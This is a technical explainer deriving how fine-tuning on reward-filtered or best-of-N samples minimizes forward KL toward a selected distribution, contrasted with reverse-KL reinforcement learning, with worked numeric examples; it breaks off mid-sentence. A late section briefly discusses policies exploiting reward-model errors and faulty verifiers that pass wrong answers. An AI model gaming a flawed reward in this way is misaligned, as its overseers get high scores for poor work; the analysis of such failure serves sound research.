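# Fine-tuning on reward-filtered samples as a forward-KL projection

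## Selected samples and the two directions of KL divergence

Filtered fine-tuning is a family of methods for improving a language model with its own outputs. A developer samples many answers from the model, selects some by a score, and trains the model on those answers with the same supervised fine-tuning loss used for human-written examples. Versions include rejection-sampling fine-tuning, expert iteration and best-of-N distillation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods for fitting models to human preferences, and lists OpenAI's WebGPT and the Llama 2 chat models among the systems that relied on it.

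Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and a scoring model gives them 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The developer keeps the first answer, discards the other three, and fine-tunes the model on the problem paired with the kept answer. If a program can check the final result, the developer may instead keep every answer that passes. Real runs repeat this over a set of prompts and draw more answers for each. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 answers per prompt, or more.

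The reward affects training only by determining which answers the model is trained on. The loss treats a selected answer exactly as it would treat one written by a human expert. The resulting model therefore depends on the distribution of the selected answers and on how the loss measures the model's distance from that distribution. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, also samples and scores answers. It can aim at the same distribution, or nearly the same one, and still produce a different model because it measures the distance in the opposite direction.

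### Policies, rewards and divergences

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The model is therefore a *policy*, a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. The *reference policy* π_ref is the model before the current round of training, and it also produces the samples unless stated otherwise. A *reward* r(x,y) is a number that rates an answer. It may come from a reward model, which is a network that predicts human preferences, or from a *verifier*, which returns 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other.

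Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the *cross-entropy* between a target distribution p and the policy,

−Σ_y p(y|x) log π(y|x),

which is the average of −log π(y|x) over answers from p. In practice the training set stands in for p. The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to the answers in the data.

Even a perfect policy has a positive cross-entropy if the target is itself random. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence removes that floor by comparing the two probabilities of each answer. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is also asymmetric, which gives two ways to measure how far a policy is from a target:

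Forward KL: KL(p || π) = Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Reverse KL: KL(π || p) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / p(y|x)]

Forward KL averages over answers from the target, while reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers. Estimating forward KL directly therefore requires samples from the target, which selection can provide. Estimating reverse KL requires fresh samples from the current policy and a way to compute each one's probability under the target, up to a constant. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes forward KL as the counterpart of maximum likelihood on a dataset, and reverse KL as the counterpart of matching a target under on-policy sampling.

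### Two policies, two verdicts

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, of which A and B are correct and C is wrong. The target gives them probabilities (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), and the model can become only one of two policies. The concentrated policy, (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), almost always gives A. The spread policy, (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), gives all three answers about equally often. With natural logarithms, the divergences are as follows.

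| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Spread | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The spread policy is much closer to the target under forward KL, while the concentrated policy is slightly closer under reverse KL. The *projection* of a target onto a family of policies is the policy in that family closest to the target under a given divergence, so the target here has a different projection onto the family for each direction of KL.

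Individual terms in the sums account for most of this. The concentrated policy has a high forward KL because it produces solution B only 2 percent of the time, while the target produces it 49 percent of the time. The term for B is 0.49 × log(0.49/0.02), or about 1.57, and the negative term for solution A offsets only a little of it. Under reverse KL, solution B is weighted by the policy's probability of 0.02, so it hardly counts. The spread policy gives the wrong answer a third of the time. Forward KL weights that answer by the target's probability of 0.02, so it adds little to the divergence. Reverse KL weights it by the policy's probability of 0.33, and this term is about 0.93, more than the whole reverse KL of the concentrated policy.

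A mode is a peak of a distribution, here solution A or solution B. Forward KL is usually called *mode-covering* because it is large when the policy gives very little probability to an answer that the target produces, and infinite when the policy gives that answer zero probability. Reverse KL is usually called *mode-seeking* because it is large when the policy produces an answer that the target rarely produces, and infinite when the target never produces that answer. Leaving out a whole peak raises reverse KL only moderately.

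According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026), a language model that cannot match its target exactly will spread over all the solutions found in sampling when trained with forward KL, and perhaps over failing answers too. With reverse KL, it will avoid failing answers but may drop some solutions.

If the family of policies contains the target, both divergences reach their minimum of zero there, so the choice of direction doesn't affect the final optimum. It can still affect the policy during training. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compares the two directions on simple categorical distributions that the model can represent fully, and finds that reverse KL can move probability onto a subset of the target's likely categories within a few gradient steps. Because fine-tuning stops after a limited number of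 steps, the direction can matter even when the model has enough capacity to match the target.

Dai and Du and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) both show that filtered fine-tuning, meaning cross-entropy training on answers that pass a verifier, minimizes forward KL from the reference policy conditioned on passing. Reinforcement learning corresponds to reverse KL, which is less obvious because its objective contains a reward but no target distribution.

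### Reinforcement learning as a reverse-KL projection

The usual objective for reinforcement learning on language models rewards good answers and charges the policy for moving away from where it started. For one prompt it is

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where E_π is an average over the policy's own answers and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term in this formula measures distance from the reference policy. It is a different quantity from the distance to a target, which appears only once one works out what the objective favors.

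To find the best policy among all distributions, differentiate J with respect to each probability π(y|x), with a multiplier ν to keep the probabilities summing to one. At the optimum,

r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β − ν = 0.

Neither β nor ν depends on y, so the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) must be proportional to exp(r(x,y)/β). The solution is the *reward-tilted policy*,

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z_β(x),

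with Z_β(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) as the constant that makes it a distribution. Every answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

A second derivation says more, because it covers the policies that are not optimal. Take logarithms in the definition of π_β and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β [log π_β(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) + log Z_β(x)].

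Substitute this into J and write the penalty as β E_π[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]. The two terms in log π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z_β(x) − β E_π[log π(y|x) − log π_β(y|x)] = β [log Z_β(x) − KL(π || π_β)].

Z_β(x) does not depend on the policy being trained, so one policy has a higher J than another exactly when its reverse KL to the tilted policy is lower. This holds within any restricted family of policies and after averaging over prompts. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimal policy in 2019 without deriving it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives a proof that makes the connection to reverse KL explicit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the identity as turning a "reward-maximization view" into a "distribution-matching" one.

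The three-answer example fits this exactly. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer probability 1/3, a verifier returns 1 for A and B and 0 for C, and β is about 0.313, so that exp(1/β) is 24.5. The tilted policy is then (24.5, 24.5, 1)/50, which is the target (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) in the table. The concentrated policy is correct 98 percent of the time and incurs a penalty of about 0.28 for leaving the reference, so J is 0.70. The spread policy is correct only 67 percent of the time, but its penalty is almost zero, so J is 0.67. For the target itself, J is 0.88. Reinforcement learning restricted to the concentrated and spread policies would favor the concentrated one, which has the lower reverse KL divergence from the target.

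With a verifier, the tilted policy also has a simple accuracy. Write Z(x), without the subscript, for the *acceptance rate*, the probability that an answer from the reference policy passes. The tilted policy then passes with probability

Z(x) e^(1/β) / [1 − Z(x) + Z(x) e^(1/β)].

The same β can thus give quite different target accuracies for different models and prompts. Dymetman calculates that a target accuracy of 90 percent requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10 percent of the time, and about twice that if it is right half the time. As β shrinks, the tilted policy's accuracy approaches 1 and its distribution approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing the verifier, which is also the distribution of verifier-selected answers.

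The identity needs β to be positive. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the objective is highest when all probability is on the answers with the top reward. If only one answer has the top reward, it gets all the probability. But a verifier usually leaves many answers tied at the top. In the example, a policy that always gives A and a policy that divides its answers evenly between A and B both score 1, so they are equally good under the objective. Some recent recipes for training reasoning models drop the penalty anyway. Others keep it but alter the rewards. Dai and Du note that GRPO, a widely used algorithm, normalizes rewards within each group of answers and clips its updates. The identity applies to such algorithms only to the extent that they optimize the objective above.

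### The target matters as well as the direction

It would be easy to conclude that reverse KL alone explains why reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, object that the target may be narrow already. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, the normalizing constant cancels and the tilted policy satisfies

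π_β(y|x) / π_β(y′|x) = [π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] × exp([r(x,y) − r(x,y′)]/β).

Small differences in reward become large differences in probability when β is small. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. If two answers have equal rewards, as any two that pass a verifier do, the factor is 1 and their odds are the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. A correct solution that is a hundred times rarer than another under the reference policy is still a hundred times rarer in the target. A user who sampled a few answers from a policy that matched this target perfectly would probably still see little variety, and minimizing forward KL toward the same target would not help.

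GX-Chen and colleagues also warn that replacing the penalty KL(π || π_ref) in the objective with its reverse, KL(π_ref || π), does not amount to forward-KL training, though the terms suggest it does. The gradient of the altered objective is not the gradient of a forward KL divergence, and its optimum need not cover all the good answers. Filtered fine-tuning differs from reinforcement learning in the direction of the divergence between policy and target, not of the penalty toward the reference.

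### Ancestry

Both sides of the comparison are older than language models. Reward-weighted regression fits a new policy by maximum likelihood to the old policy's actions, weighted by their returns. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) traces the method to Peters and Schaal (2007), who built on Dayan and Hinton (1997). With a verifier and one answer per prompt, each weight is 0 or 1, and the method is filtered fine-tuning. The tilted policy comes from optimal control, where Todorov and Kappen studied KL penalties in the 2000s, and from the treatment of control as probabilistic inference, which Levine reviews in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). In that treatment, the reference policy is a prior, the exponentiated reward is evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior that training approximates.

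## The distribution that each selection rule samples from

Selecting answers is a form of conditioning, so Bayes' rule gives the distribution of whatever a selection rule keeps. Let a(x,y) be the probability that the rule keeps answer y once the reference policy has produced it. The kept answers follow

p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) a(x,y) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) a(x,y).

Z(x) is the acceptance rate for any selection rule, not only a verifier. An answer that the reference policy never produces has zero probability under p, however good it is. The target depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of keeping different answers, so halving all of these probabilities leaves the target unchanged but doubles the number of samples needed.

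### Answers that pass a verifier

With a verifier, a(x,y) is 1 for a passing answer and 0 for any other. The result is the *filtered distribution*,

π_filt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / Z(x) if y passes, and 0 otherwise.

In Dymetman's example, the reference policy gives five possible answers the probabilities (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25). Only the first three answers are valid. Their probabilities sum to 0.5, so filtering doubles them and gives (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). The second answer is 2.2 times as likely as the first both before and after filtering.

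Many other distributions also contain only valid answers. The filtered distribution is the one closest to the reference policy, and the proof takes one line. Let q be any distribution over valid answers. Wherever q is positive, π_ref equals Z(x) π_filt, and therefore

KL(q || π_ref) = KL(q || π_filt) + log [1/Z(x)].

The last term does not depend on q, so the divergence is smallest at q = π_filt, where it equals −log Z(x). In the example, this minimum is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The divergence is 2.30 for a policy that always gives the first answer and 0.75 for one that splits equally among the three valid answers. The minimum depends only on the acceptance rate Z(x), and is 4.6 for a prompt that the model solves once in a hundred attempts.

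The reward-tilted policy approaches the filtered distribution as β goes to zero, and Dymetman gives the remaining distance as

KL(π_filt || π_β) = log [1 + e^(−1/β) (1 − Z(x))/Z(x)],

which vanishes as β shrinks. He also inverts the formula for the tilted policy's accuracy, which gives the β for a chosen share μ of valid answers:

β = 1 / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − Z(x))/Z(x))].

In the five-answer example, a share of 90 percent requires a β of 1/log 9, or about 0.455, and gives the tilted policy (0.18, 0.396, 0.324, 0.05, 0.05). A developer can estimate Z(x) from a batch of reference samples and then compute β.

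The divergence from the reference policy rises steeply near full validity. In the example, it is 0.37 at 90 percent valid, 0.64 at 99 percent and 0.69 at 100 percent. The increase from 50 to 90 percent valid accounts for about half of the total, and the last ten points account for the rest. A plain filter's target distribution is always 100 percent valid. To target 90 percent in this example, a developer would have to deliberately keep one in nine wrong answers.

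### Answers above a reward threshold

A threshold τ turns a reward model into a verifier that passes an answer when r(x,y) ≥ τ. The formulas for the filtered distribution still apply, with Z(x) as the probability of reaching the threshold. The threshold discards all further information in the reward. If τ is 0.7, answers that score 0.71 and 0.99 keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference policy.

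Suppose four answers, ordered from lowest to highest reward, have reference probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A threshold that admits only the last two changes the probabilities to (0, 0, 0.667, 0.333). The divergence from the reference policy is −log 0.3, or 1.20, and the best answer is still only half as likely as the second best. A stricter threshold that admits only the best answer raises the divergence to 2.30.

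Dymetman shows that when some answers attain the maximum reward, the tilted policy converges, as β goes to zero, to the reference policy conditioned on those answers. The strictest threshold gives the same distribution. Looser thresholds remove low-scoring answers completely and preserve the relative probabilities of the rest. A tilt with positive, finite β keeps every answer but changes the relative probabilities of any two with different rewards.

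One threshold for all prompts also filters answers much more strictly on some prompts than on others. It may keep nearly every answer to an easy prompt and one in a thousand to a hard one. Keeping the top tenth of each prompt's answers instead gives a divergence of about log 10, or 2.3, on every prompt.

### Exact samples from the tilted policy

Random acceptance can reproduce the tilted policy exactly. Let r_max be the highest possible reward, and keep each sampled answer with probability

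a(x,y) = exp[(r(x,y) − r_max)/β].

The factor exp(−r_max/β) is the same for every answer and cancels, so the kept answers follow a distribution proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). This is classical rejection sampling, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates it as a folklore result. If the four answers above have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 and β is 1, the rule keeps them with probabilities 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1. The kept answers then follow the distribution (0.085, 0.173, 0.314, 0.427), and the rule keeps 23 percent of all samples.

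With realistic rewards, the rule keeps far fewer samples. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers a typical answer that scores 1 below the best possible one, with β at 0.1. The acceptance rate is then about e^(−10), or 0.00005, so the rule needs about 22,000 samples for each one it keeps. It also needs a value for r_max, which a developer seldom knows. The rule still samples from the exact target distribution if r_max is set too high, but each excess of 0.1 divides the acceptance rate by e at this β. If r_max is set too low, answers that score above it would need a keeping probability greater than 1, so the samples no longer follow the target distribution.

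Xiong and colleagues propose approaching the target in stages, through tilted policies with decreasing β. In their example, eleven stages raise the acceptance rate at each stage to about 40 percent. The higher rate helps only if each stage has a model that already samples from the previous stage's target. Otherwise, the eleven rates multiply back to e^(−10). In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the staged method reached a reward of 2.59, against 2.25 for a single stage. Both runs used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, so the gain may not carry over to cross-entropy training.

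Another option is to keep every sample and weight it by exp(r(x,y)/β). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, 2026) approximate tilted policies this way, using pools of 8,192 answers per prompt. They use the weights for evaluation, but using them in a supervised loss would give a form of reward-weighted regression. Weighting cannot add good answers that the pool lacks. At the acceptance rate in Xiong and colleagues' example, exact rejection would keep fewer than one answer on average from a pool of that size, and weighting would concentrate most of the weight on a few answers.

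Papers on language models often use "rejection sampling" for a different procedure, as Xiong and colleagues point out. In the Llama 2 report, for instance, the term means taking the best of several answers.

### The best of N answers

Best-of-N selection draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It yields one answer per prompt at a fixed cost, but an answer's chance of being the winner now depends on the others in the batch. Suppose that no two answers have the same reward. Let p_≤(y) be the probability that a random reference answer scores no higher than y, and p_<(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all N answers do, which has probability p_≤(y)^N. Subtracting the probability that the winner scores strictly lower than y leaves

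π_BoN(y) = p_≤(y)^N − p_<(y)^N,

the form in which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state the distribution. For the four answers above and N = 4, the calculation is as follows.

| | Worst answer | Second | Third | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| p_≤ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
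| p_≤ to the fourth power | 0.0256 | 0.2401 | 0.6561 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 probability | 0.026 | 0.215 | 0.416 | 0.344 |
| Ratio to reference | 0.064 | 0.715 | 2.08 | 3.44 |

The third answer is the most frequent winner, because the best answer turns up in only 34 percent of batches.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, write the same distribution as a reweighting of the reference policy. Their Theorem 1 is

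π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) × p_≤(y)^(N−1) × Σ_{i=1}^{N} [p_<(y)/p_≤(y)]^(i−1).

The formula follows from factoring the difference of the two Nth powers, since p_≤(y) − p_<(y) is π_ref(y). The middle factor is the probability that none of the other N − 1 answers beats y. The sum corrects for batches that contain y more than once, and it lies between 1 and N. Since the middle factor is at most 1, best-of-N selection can raise an answer's probability at most N-fold, whereas a tilted policy has no such limit. For example, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in 10,000 under best-of-100, whatever its reward.

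Comparing Theorem 1 with the formula for the tilted policy gives a reward for which best-of-N is the exact optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning:

r_BoN(y) = log p_≤(y) + [1/(N − 1)] log Σ_{i=1}^{N} [p_<(y)/p_≤(y)]^(i−1), with β = 1/(N − 1).

The first term is the logarithm of the answer's reward quantile, its rank among reference answers. The second is never more than log N/(N − 1). If each answer is rare, the second term is nearly the same for all but the worst answers. It then has little effect, because adding a constant to the reward does not change the distribution. In the four-answer example, the answers are too common for this, and the quantile term alone would give the best answer a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.34.

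Doubling the quantile always adds log 2 to this reward. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd therefore adds as much reward as moving from the median to the top, and Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-N works more by avoiding bad answers than by seeking excellent ones. The reward also depends only on rank, so any increasing transformation of the original reward leaves the target unchanged. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) makes the same observation about multiplying the reward by a positive constant. For a tilted policy, doubling the reward is equivalent to halving β, so a developer who replaces the reward model has to tune β again, while N in best-of-N keeps the same meaning.

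### How far best-of-N moves the policy

The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N and the reference policy, log N − (N − 1)/N, is exact in the limit where every answer's probability approaches zero. In that limit, the quantile u of a random reference answer is uniform between 0 and 1, and the quantile of the best of N answers has density N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is therefore log N + (N − 1) E[log u], where the expectation is over the best answer's quantile. This expectation is −1/N, which gives the formula.

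The formula is only an upper bound for language models, as Beirami and colleagues proved after many papers had treated it as exact. In the four-answer example the true divergence is 0.587 and the bound is 0.636. The difference can be much larger when the best answer is common. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, because best-of-N can at most give the better answer every time, but the formula gives 3.62 at N = 100. Beirami and colleagues also show that the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ if no answer has a probability above δ. The formula should therefore be accurate for long, free-form answers and moderate N, and misleading for short answers or for models that are nearly certain of their output.

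Even the upper bound grows slowly with N. Doubling N adds at most about 0.69, and the bound is only 8.0 at N = 8,192, the largest value that Aouad and colleagues tried.

A verifier gives every passing answer a score of 1, which violates the assumption that all rewards differ. If the developer breaks ties at random, the winner passes with probability 1 − (1 − Z(x))^N. A passing winner follows the filtered distribution, and a failing winner follows the reference policy conditioned on failure. This mixture is exactly a tilted policy under the verifier's reward, with the β that Dymetman's formula gives for that share of passing answers. In his five-answer example, best-of-4 selects a passing answer 94 percent of the time, which corresponds to a β of 0.37. If the developer discards batches without a passing answer, the winner follows the filtered distribution.

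### Reshaped rewards

Best-of-N is one case of a general result by Anil and colleagues, who work with diffusion models, a class of image and molecule generators. Their framework, GRAFT, covers rules in which the chance of keeping a sample depends on its reward, its rank in the batch, the sample itself and the rest of the batch. Averaging that chance over the possible batches gives the a(x,y) of the general formula. The lemma is that the kept samples are the optimum of a KL-regularized problem with a *reshaped reward* r̂, where

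r̂(x,y)/β = log a(x,y).

Such a reward must exist, because any distribution over answers that the reference policy can produce is optimal for some reward, namely the logarithm of the distribution's ratio to the reference policy. The lemma is useful because it gives the reward explicitly. If the rule depends only on reward and rank, and favors higher values of both, the reshaped reward never decreases as the original reward rises.

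When the rule keeps the best K of M samples, an answer survives if fewer than K of the other M − 1 score higher, and r̂/β is the logarithm of the probability that it survives. Keeping the best two of four retains a median answer 50 percent of the time, an answer at the 90th percentile 97 percent of the time, and the best possible answer always. Keeping only the best one lowers the first two figures to 12.5 and 73 percent. Keeping two instead of one doubles the data per batch but barely favors the best possible answer over one at the 90th percentile.

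Removing duplicates also changes the target. Anil and colleagues keep one copy of each distinct molecule that passes a stability check, to preserve variety. An answer's share of the kept data is then proportional to its probability of appearing in the batch at least once, so rare valid answers gain share and common ones lose it. In Dymetman's example, with batches of ten, the target changes from (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0) to about (0.27, 0.38, 0.35, 0, 0).

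The term "reward-tilted" is thus literally true of some rules and only loosely true of others.

| Selection rule | Implied r̂/β | Relation to the supplied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all answers that pass a verifier | 0 if the answer passes, −∞ if not | The limit of the tilt as β goes to 0 |
| Keep all answers above a threshold | 0 above, −∞ below | Depends only on which side of τ the reward falls |
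| Keep with probability exp[(r − r_max)/β] | (r − r_max)/β | Exact tilt at the chosen β |
| Best of N with a verifier, random ties | One value for passing answers, a lower one for failing answers | Exact tilt, at a β that varies with Z(x) |
| Best of N with distinct rewards | (N − 1) r_BoN | Depends only on rank |
| Best K of M with distinct rewards | Log probability that fewer than K others score higher | Depends only on rank |
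| One copy of each passing answer | Log of the average of 1/(number of copies), −∞ for failures | Also depends on how common the answer is |

The gap in average reward between best-of-n and the tilted policy at the same divergence depends on how the rewards are spread. In the four-answer example, best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.587 from the reference policy. If the rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, its average reward is 2.08, and the tilted policy reaches 2.13. If the rewards are instead 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3, the ranking is unchanged, so best-of-4 is the same distribution, and its average reward is 1.14. The tilted policy reaches 1.64 because it can put more probability on the one answer with a much higher reward.

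Measured rewards seem closer to the evenly spaced case. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) estimates the highest average reward attainable at each divergence for a 1-billion-parameter summarization model and a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained for safety. Best-of-N came close to this optimum throughout, though it cannot reach it exactly at finite N. Three common training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) stayed well below it. Best-of-N needed N near 10,000 to reach the highest divergences. The optimum is also hardest to estimate there, and the estimate used 10,000 samples per prompt, so the agreement is more convincing at moderate N.

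A policy can have almost the same expected reward as the tilted policy and still differ from it considerably. If the two have the same reverse KL to the reference, the identity linking the reinforcement learning objective to reverse KL implies that the policy's reverse KL to the tilted policy is its reward shortfall divided by β. A shortfall of 0.01 therefore gives a divergence of 0.01 at β = 1 and 1 at β = 0.01.

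### Wrong answers that pass the filter

The filtered distribution includes every answer that the filter accepts, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the verifier in Dymetman's example mistakenly passes the fourth answer, which has a reference probability of 0.25. The acceptance rate rises to 0.75 and the target becomes (0.133, 0.293, 0.240, 0.333, 0). The wrong answer is now the most common one in the training data. Its odds against each correct answer are the same as under the reference policy, because the filter accepts them all. Drawing more samples does not help, because the wrong answer is part of the target distribution.

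Let s be the share of reference answers that are correct, t the fraction of correct answers that pass, and f the fraction of wrong answers that pass. The share of wrong answers in the target is

(1 − s) f / [s t + (1 − s) f].

Accepted samples are more often wrong on harder prompts. If the verifier accepts every correct answer (t = 1) and 5 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.05), then 5 percent of accepted samples are wrong on a prompt that the model gets right half the time, and 71 percent are wrong on a prompt that it gets right 2 percent of the time. False rejections are less visible. If the verifier always rejects a particular correct answer, perhaps because of its format, that answer has zero probability in the target.

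Reinforcement learning with the same faulty verifier has the same problem, since its tilted policy also preserves the odds between any two answers with equal rewards. Graded rewards can make the problem worse. If a reward model scores an answer too high by ε, the tilted policy multiplies that answer's odds by an extra factor of e^(ε/β). An error of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 20 at β = 0.1 and by about 400 at β = 0.05. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the resulting loss in true reward and find the same exponential dependence on the error and on 1/β.

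Under best-of-N, errors in the reward model can raise the probability of any one answer to at most N times its probability under the reference policy. Because best-of-N uses only the ranking of answers, it is unaffected by errors in the reward's scale, though it remains vulnerable to errors in the ranking. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this dependence on rank alone makes it more robust to exploitation of the reward model's flaws. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the optimal win rate against the reference policy, provided the reward model ranks typical pairs of answers well. They also note that a large N still selects answers that score highly but are poor.

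How far a developer can push selection therefore depends on the reward model. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They then chose the N that gave the highest true reward. The gain at that point grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, for both best-of-N and exponential tilting.

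## Why training on selected samples minimizes forward KL

Whatever rule a developer uses to select answers, the kept ones are samples from some target p(y|x). The supervised loss on those samples measures the forward KL from the target to the policy, up to a constant. To see this for one prompt, split the logarithm in the definition of forward KL:

KL(p || π) = Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / π(y|x)]

= Σ_y p(y|x) log p(y|x) − Σ_y p(y|x) log π(y|x)

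= −H(p) + CE(p, π).

CE(p, π) is the cross-entropy that supervised fine-tuning minimizes. H(p) = −Σ_y p(y|x) log p(y|x) is the *entropy* of the target, which measures how varied the selected answers are. Because H(p) does not depend on π, lowering the cross-entropy by 0.3 also lowers the forward KL by 0.3. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) gives the same identity for pretraining and for supervised fine-tuning on any fixed dataset.

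Training replaces the sum over all possible answers with an average over n kept ones, −(1/n) Σ_i log π(y_i|x). Each y_i is drawn from p, so for any fixed policy the expected value of this average is CE(p, π). An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the ordinary token-by-token loss is the same quantity.

In Dymetman's five-answer example, the filtered distribution is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). The loss starts at 1.74, the reference policy's cross-entropy on samples from this distribution, and cannot fall below the distribution's entropy, 1.05. The difference of 0.69 is the forward KL, which again equals −log Z(x). If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the forward KL is 4.6, which is less than 0.005 per token over a 1,000-token solution. The average token loss may therefore barely move while accuracy rises from 1 percent toward 100.

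Write θ for the model's parameters. Since the entropy is constant, the gradient is

∇_θ KL(p || π_θ) = −E_p[∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)].

If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a gradient step would change each score in proportion to p(y|x) − π(y|x). Starting from the reference policy in the five-answer example, the changes are proportional to (+0.10, +0.22, +0.18, −0.25, −0.25). The changes reach zero when the policy equals the target.

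The derivation requires a target that stays fixed while θ changes, but the samples need not come from the model being trained. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that with any other generator, the loss fits that generator's distribution conditioned on success. This applies even to small changes in sampling. For example, sampling from the reference policy at a low temperature, which favors likely tokens, and then filtering the results gives a narrower target than the filtered distribution π_filt.

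### Weighting all the samples

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, work out what the supervised loss fits when a developer weights the samples instead of discarding some. Let q be the distribution that produces the samples, w(x,y) ≥ 0 the weight, and w̄(x) the average weight for a prompt. Define the distribution p_w(y|x) = q(y|x) w(x,y) / w̄(x). Then

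−E_q[w(x,y) log π(y|x)] = w̄(x) CE(p_w, π) = w̄(x) [KL(p_w || π) + H(p_w)].

The relative weights of answers to the same prompt determine the target, and the average weight determines how much the prompt counts. Filtering is the special case where the weight w is 1 for passing answers and 0 for the rest.

Training on samples from π_ref, each weighted by exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z_β(x), fits the reward-tilted policy π_β. Multiplying π_ref by this weight gives π_β, and the average weight under π_ref is 1 for every prompt. In the five-answer example with β = 0.455, each valid answer gets a weight of 1.8 and each invalid one 0.2. In practice Z_β(x) is unknown. Shu and colleagues estimate it by averaging exp(r(x,y)/β) over the samples for the prompt, and they call the resulting procedure BOLT.

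If the sampler q differs from π_ref, the weights need an extra factor of π_ref/q. For example, *Learning When to Think* (Lin, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trains an image-reading model to choose between short answers and long reasoning. Its sample pool holds 70 percent short answers and 30 percent long ones, but the intended reference is an even mixture. The paper therefore multiplies the weights of short answers by about 0.71 and those of long ones by 1.67.

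Shu and colleagues compared BOLT with Refit, which uses the raw reward as the weight, on samples from the same reference policy. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 90.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with BOLT and 89.2 percent with Refit. On the harder MATH benchmark, it reached 62.0 and 58.4 percent. The researchers attribute the gains to BOLT's match with the tilted policy. But these are single runs, and the two methods also weight prompts differently. With a reward of 0 or 1, Refit's average weight for a prompt is its acceptance rate, so easy prompts count more, whereas BOLT's average weight is always 1. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the target from that of the prompt weights.

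Weighting is also noisy when good answers are rare. Shu and colleagues show that if a fraction 1 − η of the target's answers pass, N reference samples are worth at most about N Z(x)/(1 − η)² samples from the target. They drew eight samples per prompt on GSM8K. If 10 percent of reference answers pass (Z(x) = 0.1) and 90 percent of the target's answers do (1 − η = 0.9), those eight are worth at most about one sample from the target.

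### I-projection and M-projection

Filtered fine-tuning involves two minimizations of KL divergence, and they are easy to confuse. Selection finds the distribution q over valid answers with the lowest KL(q || π_ref), which is the filtered distribution. This is an *I-projection*, or information projection, in which the distribution being chosen is the first argument of the divergence. Training then solves

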